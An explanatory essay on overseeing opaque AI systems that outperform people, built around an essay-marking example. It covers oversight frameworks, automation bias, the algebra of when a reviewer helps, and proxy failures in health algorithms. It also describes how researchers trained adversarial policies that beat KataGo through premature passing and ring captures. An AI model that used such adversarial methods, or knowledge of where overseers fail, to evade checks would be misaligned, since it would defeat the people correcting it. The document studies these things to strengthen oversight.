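# Human oversight of opaque systems that decide better than people

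## What does it mean to control a system that decides better than people and that nobody fully understands?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when it threatens harm. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and many company policies rely on it. The idea is fairly simple when the overseer is better at the job than the system. It is much less simple when the system makes fewer mistakes than the people watching it and even its designers cannot explain how it arrived at a particular result.

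To see where the difficulty comes from, suppose an exam board has 200,000 essays from past years, each with a teacher's mark from 1 to 6. The board hires a company to build a model, a computer program that takes the text of an essay and outputs a mark. Exam authorities do use such programs, though theirs are messier.

### How training makes a model that nobody can read

The model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns text into a mark. They start out random, so the first marks are nonsense. Training corrects the parameters a little at a time.

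A toy version with two parameters can be worked by hand. The mark is *a* times the essay's length in hundreds of words, plus *b* times the number of linking words such as "however". If *a* starts at 0.5 and *b* at 0.25, an essay of 500 words with two linking words gets 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 2 = 3. The teacher gave it a 4, so the squared error is (3 − 4)² = 1. Calculus gives the slope of that error as 2 × (3 − 4) × 5 = −10 for *a* and 2 × (3 − 4) × 2 = −4 for *b*. A negative slope means that raising the parameter slightly would reduce the error. The training program therefore moves each parameter in the opposite direction to its slope, by a hundredth of the slope's size, so *a* rises to 0.6 and *b* to 0.29. The same essay now gets 3.58, closer to the teacher's 4. The program repeats this with each of the other essays, usually going through the whole set several times.

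Nobody chose the value 0.6, but anyone can say what *a* means in the toy because a person decided that it would multiply the length. A modern language model has millions or billions of parameters, and nobody assigned them meanings in this way. The model takes in words as lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic, each of which combines the results of the layer before. No designer programmed it to count linking words or anything else. The corrections produced whatever quantities it computes on the way to a mark, and most of them may not match any word that a teacher would use about an essay.

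The company's engineers still know a good deal about the model. They wrote the correction rule and chose the essays. They also kept 20,000 essays out of training, ran the finished model on them, and can report that it landed within one mark of the teacher on, say, 95 in 100. If script 4,117 gets a 4 and the student asks why, the engineers can print every multiplication that led to the mark. The printout would be complete and correct, but it wouldn't contain a reason like "clear argument, thin evidence". They can also delete a paragraph and see the mark fall to 3, but that only shows the effect of that paragraph in that essay. Researchers have had partial success at interpreting the internal workings of such models, but not enough to explain why script 4,117 got a 4.

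People also call systems opaque for other reasons, and the remedies differ. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016), a study of systems such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring, separated three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. In the example, the company might refuse to show its model to the board, and a contract or a court could force it to do so. The second is a lack of technical skill, which a head teacher who cannot read code can remedy by hiring someone who can. The third comes from the character of machine learning and the scale at which it becomes useful, and it affects even the designers, who have full access and the necessary skill. In this strict sense, a system is opaque if nobody can explain its individual results from its inner workings. A law that compels disclosure would end the secrecy, but nobody would be able to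 explain the result for script 4,117.

Engineers could control earlier machines by reading and changing their logic, but this is mostly impossible with systems that learn from data. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the history of those earlier machines from steam engines, which people ran directly with valves, through factory robots that followed a program, to adaptive cruise control, which reacted to radar readings within fixed rules.

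### What "better than people" measures

A system outperforms people if it makes fewer or less serious errors than qualified people on a stated task, by a stated measure. Whether it does so depends a good deal on the measure chosen.

Weather forecasting has an excellent measure of decision quality, because forecasts can be checked against the weather that follows. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested GenCast, a model that learned from four decades of past weather. The paper compared GenCast's forecasts for a later year with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, whose system simulates the physics of the atmosphere and was the leading one of its type. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 combinations of weather variable, height and time ahead. The result shows a learned system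 beating the best previous method, which was a physics simulation rather than a human forecaster. The European Centre has run its own learned system in daily service alongside the physics model since February 2025. Games have an equally clear measure, and Liu and Xu cite AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading players of the board game Go, as a case of machine decisions surpassing human ones.

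This problem is older than it sounds. In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the American psychologist Paul Meehl collected about twenty comparisons between experts' forecasts about people, such as whether a student would succeed or a parolee reoffend, and the forecasts of statistical rules. In almost every comparison, the rule did at least as well as the expert. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later distinguished the clinical method, in which a person thinks the information over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference, from the mechanical method, in which a formal procedure, such as an equation, turns the same information into a prediction.

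*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) was the fullest early comparison of the two methods. It is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, so its advantage was steady but modest. The advantage lies in combining many pieces of information into one judgement, which people do less well than gathering the information.

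Meehl's rules were easy to read. A clerk could work through one with a pencil, and a critic could object to a specific weight. A system can therefore be accurate without being opaque. The essay model is certainly opaque, but showing that it is accurate is harder than it was for weather forecasts.

No later event will reveal what mark script 4,117 deserved, so the board can compare the model's mark only with marks given by people. That comparison can hide a bias that the teachers share. We can model a teacher's mark as *q* + *b* + *e*, where *q* is the quality of the essay, *b* is the shared bias (a weakness for long essays, perhaps), and *e* is the individual teacher's scatter, which averages zero and has variance σ². Two teachers who mark the same essay differ only by their scatter, so their average squared difference is 2σ². If the scatter of thousands of teachers cancels out in training,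 the model gives *q* + *b*, and its average squared difference from any one teacher is σ², half that between two teachers.

The company can therefore truthfully say that the model agrees with teachers better than teachers agree with each other. This is a real improvement, since a student's mark no longer depends on which teacher happened to grade the work. But the model keeps all of the shared bias *b*, and the test cannot detect it because the teachers' marks used for comparison have the same bias. Those marks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that the model learns in place of what people want. To find *b*, the board would need evidence from outside this set of marks, such as marks that a panel had argued over or a record of how the students wrote two years later.

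If the model makes serious errors on 3 per cent of essays and teachers make them on 5 per cent, the model is better on average, but its errors may all be on essays that no teacher would get wrong. For example, it might misjudge an answer written as a letter if its training data contained no letters.

### Oversight and control

Many writers use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" for operational measures that act before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for policy, governance and review after the event. If a model marks essays, for example, a rule that sends every essay under 100 words to a teacher is control, and an annual audit of the marks is oversight. They add that oversight can prevent harm only if somebody has control to exercise. An audit may find that students from one region lose half a mark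 for their dialect, but this helps the students only if an official can correct the marks or withdraw the model.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight more broadly, as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Under this definition, a teacher who stops a wrong mark before it goes out is performing oversight, whereas Manheim and Homewood would call it control. The broader usage is more practical, since a board that assigns somebody to watch the marks will also want that person to be able to stop one. Control is then the power that oversight draws on, which Manheim and Homewood define, borrowing from management research, as "the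 capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action".

Liu and Xu set a high bar for how much the holder of that power must understand. They write about meaningful human control, a phrase that the campaign group Article 36 introduced in a 2013 report on British weapons and that has since spread to AI in general. They say it combines understanding, intervention and responsibility that others can trace, and that the understanding must cover how the system makes its decisions. Taken literally, this means that no opaque system can be under meaningful human control.

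Manheim and Homewood ask for something more attainable, though still demanding. The overseer should generally understand the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts fit together, and how it responds to different sorts of change. Instruments can help, as a speedometer lets a driver judge speed more accurately than by eye. They say that tools for explaining AI systems are often critical too. The purpose of this understanding is to detect failures, which a person can often do without being able to explain them. The exam board could learn from a few hundred double-marked scripts that the model is unreliable on poetry questions, and stop using it for those questions, without knowing what goes wrong inside it.

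Manheim and Homewood point out that reviewers miss things either because they are fallible or because they lack the understanding needed to find a given type of failure. More review helps only with the first problem. For example, ten teachers who all favour long essays will not discover *b* by reading more essays.

Limits that engineers set in advance can replace some human attention, as in a car's fuel-injection system, which works too fast for anyone to supervise. Manheim and Homewood note that the engineers must be able to define every relevant situation beforehand. They can do this for the dose of fuel, but nobody has such a definition of a good essay.

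### In, on and over the loop

Most discussions of oversight define it by where a person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and acts on it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the three usual positions. A person in the loop approves each decision, as a teacher would by confirming every mark before release. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, like a supervising examiner who watches marks go out and can halt them. A person over the loop sets the objectives and reviews the totals, as a chief examiner would. Approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, people who monitor become less vigilant over time, and a review of totals comes late for the individual student. The book recommends layering the three positions according to the stakes.

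People use these terms less consistently than that scheme suggests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces "in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where a user must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where a person must authorise an attack; and machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. European Union guidance from 2019, summarised in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), describes a "human in command" who has ultimate authority over the system. In *Preposition Salad*, Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) say inconsistent use leaves readers unsure what kind of oversight is meant. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "in the loop" mostly serves to make systems look safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products look clean.

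Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) offers a sharper test, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes as causal. A person is in the loop, as part of the process, if the process cannot produce an output without them. A person on the loop stands outside the normal course of events and can prevent, change or override the output. Only the person on the loop exercises oversight in the strict sense. A teacher who must click "approve" on every mark, and does so routinely, is a step in the process and provides no oversight.

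This view is stricter than the common one, which treats approval of every case as the strongest safeguard available. It seems right about the teacher who just clicks, but less obviously right about one who reads each script first and sometimes refuses. The two differ in whether the teacher forms her own judgement, which the diagram of the process doesn't show. Baum and Laux treat this as a separate question, asking whether the person and the system judge independently or whether the system's output has become part of how the person sees the case.

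They also divide the outside position by when the overseer acts. The overseer can limit beforehand what the system may do, intervene while it runs, or review its records afterwards. Faas and colleagues followed university tutors for three months who did this last kind of oversight, reading logs of a learning assistant's chats with students.

### Layers of oversight and the conditions for them

Gaube and colleagues drop the loop as the organising picture and begin with two layers. The task layer holds the system, the people who use it, and the job. The oversight layer holds the people who watch the task layer and can change it. They then split the oversight layer into at least three:

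- Real-time oversight acts on single outputs before they do harm. An examiner changes one mark.
- Systemic oversight acts on the system or on the way people use it. An engineer follows the marks over many weeks, looks for drift (a change in performance because the essays or the world have changed), and retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. An official at the exam regulator reads the complaints and orders the retraining.

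The definitions are imprecise. The paper describes compliance oversight as real-time monitoring, but its own example is a hospital officer who works from patient reports, which may arrive late. The split is still useful because it shows which layer should handle each problem. An examiner reading one script at a time cannot see that marks have crept upwards since March, so that problem belongs to a different layer. The layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. For example, a radiologist who overrides a wrong finding on a brain scan can also report the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the system.

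In this framework, oversight can be "effective" at three levels. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The next is error detection, and the most demanding is synergy, where the person and system together do better than either alone. Synergy is hard to achieve when the system already outperforms its overseers, because every mistaken correction makes the joint result worse.

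Whatever oversight is meant to achieve, the overseer has to notice problems and be able to act on them. Gaube and colleagues name three conditions for successful monitoring and two for successful intervention.

| Condition | What it requires | In the essay example |
|---|---|---|
| Information availability | The relevant signs reach the overseer in time | The examiner sees the script, the mark and the model's confidence before results day |
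| Information detection | The overseer notices the signs | One wrong mark stands out among 400 routine ones |
| Information interpretation | The overseer reads the signs correctly | The examiner can tell a model error from an unusual but fair mark |
| Oversight capability | The overseer has the authority, skill, awareness and willingness to act | The board lets the examiner change a mark, and she is prepared to |
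| Intervention feasibility | An action exists that is affordable and quick enough | Teachers are available to re-mark a whole school's scripts |

The framework grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in the summer of 2025. Gaube and colleagues tried it by completing a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that it would be unclear which of two official overseers was responsible. This is some evidence that the template helps people find gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether harm falls when an organisation fills those gaps.

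Of the five conditions, interpretation suffers most when the system is the better judge. Suppose the model marks 90 per cent of scripts correctly and the examiner 80 per cent, that their errors are independent, and that there is some way to measure this. The model is right and the examiner wrong on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18 per cent of scripts, and the reverse is true on 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent. When only one of them is right, it is the model more than twice as often as the examiner. On these figures, an examiner who would give a script a 3 and sees that the model gave it a 4 should suspect her own mark first. To overrule the model with good reason, she needs further evidence, such as a low confidence score, a question type on which the model has failed before, or a run of similar scripts from the same school.

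## If the system decides better, why should people oversee it at all?

If the examiner should usually defer to the model, the exam board could stop using her altogether. The board would save her fee, pupils would get their results sooner, and more of the marks would be right. Anyone who wants to keep her needs to explain what she adds.

### The case for leaving the system alone

Doctors have long prescribed drugs without knowing how they work, when there was evidence that patients got better. They prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

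Plausible explanations in medicine often turn out to be wrong. Surgeons long preferred the most extensive form of breast removal for cancer because they thought taking more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it didn't. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, although most had a respectable theory behind them. So if a hospital chooses a diagnostic method that somebody can explain over a more accurate system that nobody can, some patients will go undiagnosed as a result, and the explanation may still be wrong.

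People are opaque too. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making has serious transparency problems. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because those critics overestimate how transparent people are. A doctor may construct her explanation of a diagnosis afterwards, and nobody can inspect the neurons that produced the diagnosis. Hill disputes this reasoning in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, and sets it out as two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that these systems should be more transparent is mistaken.

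Oversight can also do damage, because an overseer may make mistaken corrections or have aims of her own. An exam board might want one standard for every school, for example, while its examiner quietly adds half a mark for pupils she feels sorry for. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the person who introduces a system to achieve certain goals from the person who oversees its recommendations and makes the final decision. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, the overseer significantly affected the outcome even when allowed to depart from only a limited number of recommendations.

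The medical argument works well against demands for an explanation before use, but much less well against oversight, because medicine heavily oversees the drugs it can't explain. Regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, doctors report side effects, and manufacturers sometimes have to withdraw a product. A careful defender of opaque medical systems asks for much the same: trials on the exact task, limits on use for other tasks, and repeated audits as clinical practice changes.

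The weak point of the double-standard argument is its second premise, which assumes that people can reasonably ask more of a system only if it is less transparent than a person. There are other grounds for asking more. For example, a model with a strange blind spot applies it to every script in the country, possibly within an hour, while a teacher with one misjudges only her own pile, and her colleagues probably don't share it. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that two kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

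### Errors that fall on one group

Suppose 100,000 pupils sit an exam. Teachers would mismark 10 per cent of the scripts, with the errors spread evenly across all pupils, while the model mismarks 5 per cent. But 4,000 of the model's 5,000 errors fall on 8,000 pupils who write in a style that was rare in its training essays.

| | Scripts | Teachers' errors | Model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 4,000 (50%) |
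| Everyone else | 92,000 | 9,200 (10%) | 1,000 (1.1%) |
| All pupils | 100,000 | 10,000 (10%) | 5,000 (5%) |

The model makes half as many errors as teachers, as the company claims, but pupils in the group now get the wrong mark five times as often as before. If teachers marked the group and the model marked everyone else, there would be 1,800 errors in total, far fewer than either would make alone. The board can therefore reduce errors overall without making marks less accurate for the group, but only if somebody knows the group exists.

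An ordinary audit might not reveal it. If a panel re-marks 500 scripts picked at random, it will find about 25 errors, the 5 per cent the company promised. Around 20 of those errors will be among the 40 or so scripts from the group. The pattern is obvious once the auditor sorts the scripts by writing style, but she has to think of doing so, and the exam board's records may not include that category.

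Whether an examiner should defer to the model when they disagree also depends on whether the pupil is in the group. Suppose again that her errors and the model's are independent. Within the group, she is right and the model wrong on 0.9 × 0.5 = 45 per cent of scripts, and the model is right and she is wrong on 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent, so she should back her own judgement at odds of nine to one. For the other 92,000 pupils, the odds favour the model by about ten to one. Trusting the model because it is better on average is therefore good advice for most pupils but bad advice for this group. An overseer who is the worse judge overall can still be better on particular cases, though she needs some way to recognise them.

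### Flaws that nobody suspected in Go programs

The 8,000 pupils are invented, but something similar has happened to the board-game programs that people often cite as proof of superhuman skill. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

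The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, by playing it repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. During a game, it could only place a stone or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo with look-ahead switched off. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new adversary against the repaired program, it exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring.

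This second adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule, with KataGo set to 4,096 search steps per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better with more search, but the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo used ten million steps per move, which can take over an hour even on an expensive home computer.

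The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from its game records and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. The researcher also won after giving the bot nine free stones. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose.

In these defeats, KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapsed just one move before the capture. An overseer who relied on that estimate would have had little reason to worry, even when a club player looking at the board could have seen the capture coming. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before they did.

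KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated version. After further training, the adversary used a slightly different ring and won 47 per cent of its games against that version at 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three repairs:

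- **More training on ring positions.** The developer had continued this training and added new positions along the way. A fresh adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the version of May 2024, at 65,536 steps per move.
- **An arms race.** Over nine rounds, the researchers trained the program to beat the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved program. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 steps, and its training had taken about a quarter of the computing power that went into the program.
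- **A different network design.** KataGo's developer had suggested that its type of network judges groups of stones by local patterns and so fails on large rings. The researchers trained a strong program with another design, a vision transformer, and it lost 78 per cent of games to a new adversary.

The repairs did make attacks harder. Another adversary trained against the arms-race program won 81 per cent of games at 512 steps but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing power, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem. But most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same ring. People handle these variations about equally easily, whereas the program had to learn them more or less one by one.

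The Go failures appeared because somebody searched for them. Fraudsters also search for weaknesses in systems, and pupils who want a better mark might too. For systems that face people with something to gain, the Go results are a strong reason to distrust a good record against ordinary opponents. They are weaker evidence about systems without an opponent, such as weather forecasting models.

### The pneumonia model and the asthma patients

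A hidden flaw can be dangerous even when no opponent is exploiting it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are opaque like the essay model. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method with one readable weight per factor. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived.

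The project also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Sending asthma patients home because a model predicted a low risk would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered it.

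The researchers inferred that the neural networks must have learned this rule too, because the networks had trained on the same kind of records, but nobody read the rule in the networks themselves. A standard accuracy test would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test records had also received intensive care, so their low risk scores would have counted as correct.

The team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the networks, such as removing asthma from the data. It rejected the networks anyway because it could not tell what else they had learned. If pregnant women had also received prompt care and done well, for example, a network might recommend sending them home too. The team chose logistic regression for use on patients. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could see the weight on asthma and change it.

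Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly higher than the 0.846 of random forests, which are hard to read. So a readable model isn't always less accurate, at least when the data are a table of 46 facts about each patient. Essays and scans are much harder to break down into such facts. The readable model again contained the asthma pattern, and it also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk. The researchers suspect that early or aggressive treatment explains those patterns too.

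One can fairly object to calling the original model flawed, since asthma patients did die less often under the care that hospitals gave them. In a later slide deck, Caruana (2022) himself calls such a model correct for a health insurer but in need of repair before it guides treatment. The mistake would have been to use a prediction of who will die under current hospital care to decide who can safely stay at home. A defender of opaque systems can reply that we should test the system on the exact decision it will make. That seems right, but somebody has to notice that the prediction and the decision concern different questions. In this case, people noticed because a readable rule clashed with what they knew about asthma.

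### A system that predicts the wrong thing well

A proxy can cause similar trouble on a much larger scale. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to fill the limited places. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm, which predicted what each patient's care would cost and treated high cost as a sign of high need.

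The researchers compared the risk scores and actual health of 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Among patients whom the algorithm rated as very high risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than white patients with similar scores.

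The reason was that Black patients had less access to care, so less money went on treating them. Healthcare Dive put the gap at an average of $1,801 a year before patients entered such programmes. For example, two equally ill patients might each generate $10,000 of bills with full access to care, but one misses appointments because the clinic is far away and costs only $8,200. A model that predicted both costs perfectly would still rank that patient lower, so more accurate cost predictions cannot fix the problem.

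Sorting the errors by group, as the exam board's auditor might, would not help either. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. The disparity appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with how ill people were. Correcting it would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained a new version on health data, which PBS reported reduced the bias by 84 per cent, in *Widely used algorithm for follow-up care in hospitals is racially biased*.

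The figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere. The same problem could arise wherever an organisation predicts something it has on record, such as costs, arrests or teachers' marks, because what it cares about is harder to record. People could find this fault without understanding the algorithm's inner workings, but they had to ask whether cost was a sensible target. A system set up to predict cost won't check that by itself.

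### Decisions that someone has to answer for

For some decisions, a correct result isn't enough. Few people care why a model predicts rain as long as the prediction is right. But a pupil expelled from school or a prisoner denied parole can reasonably expect that somebody considered their case and can explain the decision.

The double-standard argument also applies here, since the head teacher's stated reason may be a rationalisation, but stating it is still useful. If the head says that the pupil started a fight, the pupil can show that she was elsewhere that afternoon. The head will also find it awkward to excuse the next pupil who starts a fight. The school's governors can judge whether the reason is good enough and discipline a head who keeps giving bad ones. These checks work without access to the head's brain, but they require that the head could have decided otherwise. If the head only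 signs a computer's verdict and has no means of assessing it, the pupil gets little more than a person to complain to.

The psychologist Joshua Greene describes a looser form of responsibility in an article by Conn (2017), *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*. A person who controls a walking robot has decided to leave each footstep to the robot. On this view, a person either makes each decision or deliberately hands it over. Greene expects deliberately handing over decisions to become hard with more flexible systems, because instructions leave so much unstated. The philosopher Patrick Lin adds in the same article that it may be unclear who is responsible when nobody has control, although he doesn't think every decision needs meaningful human control.

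Someone who hands over decisions in this way can still answer for a lot. A hospital manager may not be able to explain why one patient scored higher than another, but she can explain why the programme predicts costs, who checked it and what it is for. Patients can tell her that cost is a bad thing to predict, and she can change it. Whether anyone can sue her is a separate question.

If people decide less accurately than the system, insisting on a person who can give reasons means accepting more wrong decisions. The other reasons for oversight don't have this drawback. Many people would probably accept it before a court sends someone to prison, but hardly anyone would accept many more errors to have a person give reasons for the mark on a practice essay. Better accuracy figures can't settle the cases in between, because the disagreement is about how much reasons are worth.

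### How far a good test result reaches

Better average performance is still a strong reason to use a system. In the exam example, if the board rejected the model altogether, the 92,000 pupils outside the group would receive 8,200 more wrong marks. It is harder to judge how far a good test result applies to cases the board hasn't tested.

Suppose the board checks 3,000 scripts and finds no disastrous marks, such as a 1 for an essay that deserves a 6. If the true rate of disasters were 1 in 1,000, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The board can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But the calculation assumes that future scripts resemble the 3,000, so it doesn't justify the same confidence about a new type of question, or about pupils who have worked out what the model rewards.

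An engineer who understands why steel bends can calculate how a bridge will behave under a load that nobody has tried. People mostly can't reason this way about an opaque system, so they need new evidence for each new kind of case, and somebody has to notice when the cases have changed. This is a good reason to continue supervision, but it doesn't necessarily justify having a person review every decision. A nurse who checked one patient's cost-based score would have seen a plausible number, because the fault only showed when researchers compared thousands of patients. But a doctor at the bedside of an asthma patient might well have refused to send her home. Someone reviewing individual decisions can catch errors that clash with what she already knows, if she is attentive enough.

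## Can a person who reviews each decision catch the system's errors?

In case review, a person checks a single decision before it takes effect and may change it. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the basic difficulty with this in process plants and aircraft, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator stayed on to watch them. A company usually installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, so when the two disagree, it is unclear which one the company should believe. It is hard to see how human judgement that wasn't good enough to make the decision could be good enough to check it, and Bainbridge concluded that the operator has "an impossible task".

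A reviewer who decides less well than the system may still catch some obvious errors, just as a passenger who can't fly may notice that the plane is heading for a mountain. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) therefore goes slightly too far in calling the human monitor's task impossible, but it is right that the task is much harder than it looks.

### Why a good machine is hard to check

Later researchers have sorted the reasons in her paper under four headings: capacity, attention, attitude and skill.

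A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, so the operator can't confirm each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has to check the details needs a computer that uses methods and works at a speed that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. That works for a program whose rules somebody wrote, but not for an opaque system.

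Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down the readings at intervals, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person who reviews individual decisions at least has something to do in each case. But if a model is right on 99 exam scripts in 100, an examiner has to read about a hundred to find one error, and can click "approve" on the others with as little attention as operators gave the readings they copied.

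People stop checking a machine that has worked well for a long time. This is one source of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Automation bias produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and commission errors, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* cites a simulator study in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers because of faulty computer output.

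Psychologists who study automation have found that people generally catch more failures when the machine is less reliable, because they keep checking it. Experts are about as prone to complacency as novices, and training doesn't eliminate it. A second reviewer may not help much either, since each can leave the checking to the other.

Operators who only watch lose their skill because they get no practice. Bainbridge adds that they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. She worried that the plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never have learned how. So the most reliable systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest spending on training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three domains a generation later and concluded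 that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies she described remained.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Simple algebra shows how much skill a reviewer needs. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a bursary, and gets a share *a* of them right. A reviewer catches a share *c* of the system's errors but overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions. Because there are only two possible answers, overturning a decision always corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right.

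The system's errors make up a share 1 − *a* of all decisions, so the reviewer repairs *c* × (1 − *a*) and spoils *f* × *a*. Review raises accuracy only if the first quantity is larger than the second, which we can rearrange as:

*c* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The right-hand side climbs steeply as the system improves.

| System's accuracy | *c* / *f* must exceed | Highest tolerable *f* if the reviewer catches 60% of errors |
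|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 15% |
| 95% | 19 | 3.2% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.6% |

If a system that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 1,000 bursary decisions, it gets 950 right and 50 wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 per cent of the errors corrects 30 of them. If she also overturns 5 per cent of the correct decisions, she creates 47.5 new errors on average, and accuracy falls from 95 to 93.25 per cent. Her manager might never suspect this, because she catches most of the errors and agrees with the system almost every time it is right.

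The rule is met exactly when more than half of the reviewer's overrides are correct. In the example, she overturned 77.5 decisions and was right about 30 of them, or 39 per cent. An organisation can therefore check a sample of past overrides and count how many were right, without estimating *a*, *c* or *f*. But it has to find out the right answer for each one, which is often impossible. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

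If the reviewer ignores the system and enters her own decision each time, and her errors are independent of the system's, then *c* is her accuracy and *f* is her error rate. In that case, the rule holds only if she is more accurate than the system. A less accurate reviewer, like the examiner with the better model, can help only by overriding the system selectively.

The rule also treats all errors as equally bad, and often they aren't. Suppose a system decides which patients can go home, and wrongly sending home a sick patient does ten times as much harm as keeping a healthy one overnight. A doctor reviews only the discharges. Given this difference in harm, the ratio she needs at 95 per cent accuracy drops from 19 to 1.9. If she catches 60 per cent of the bad discharges and blocks 5 per cent of the good ones, her ratio is 12, so she does far more good than harm, even though the total number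 of errors goes up.

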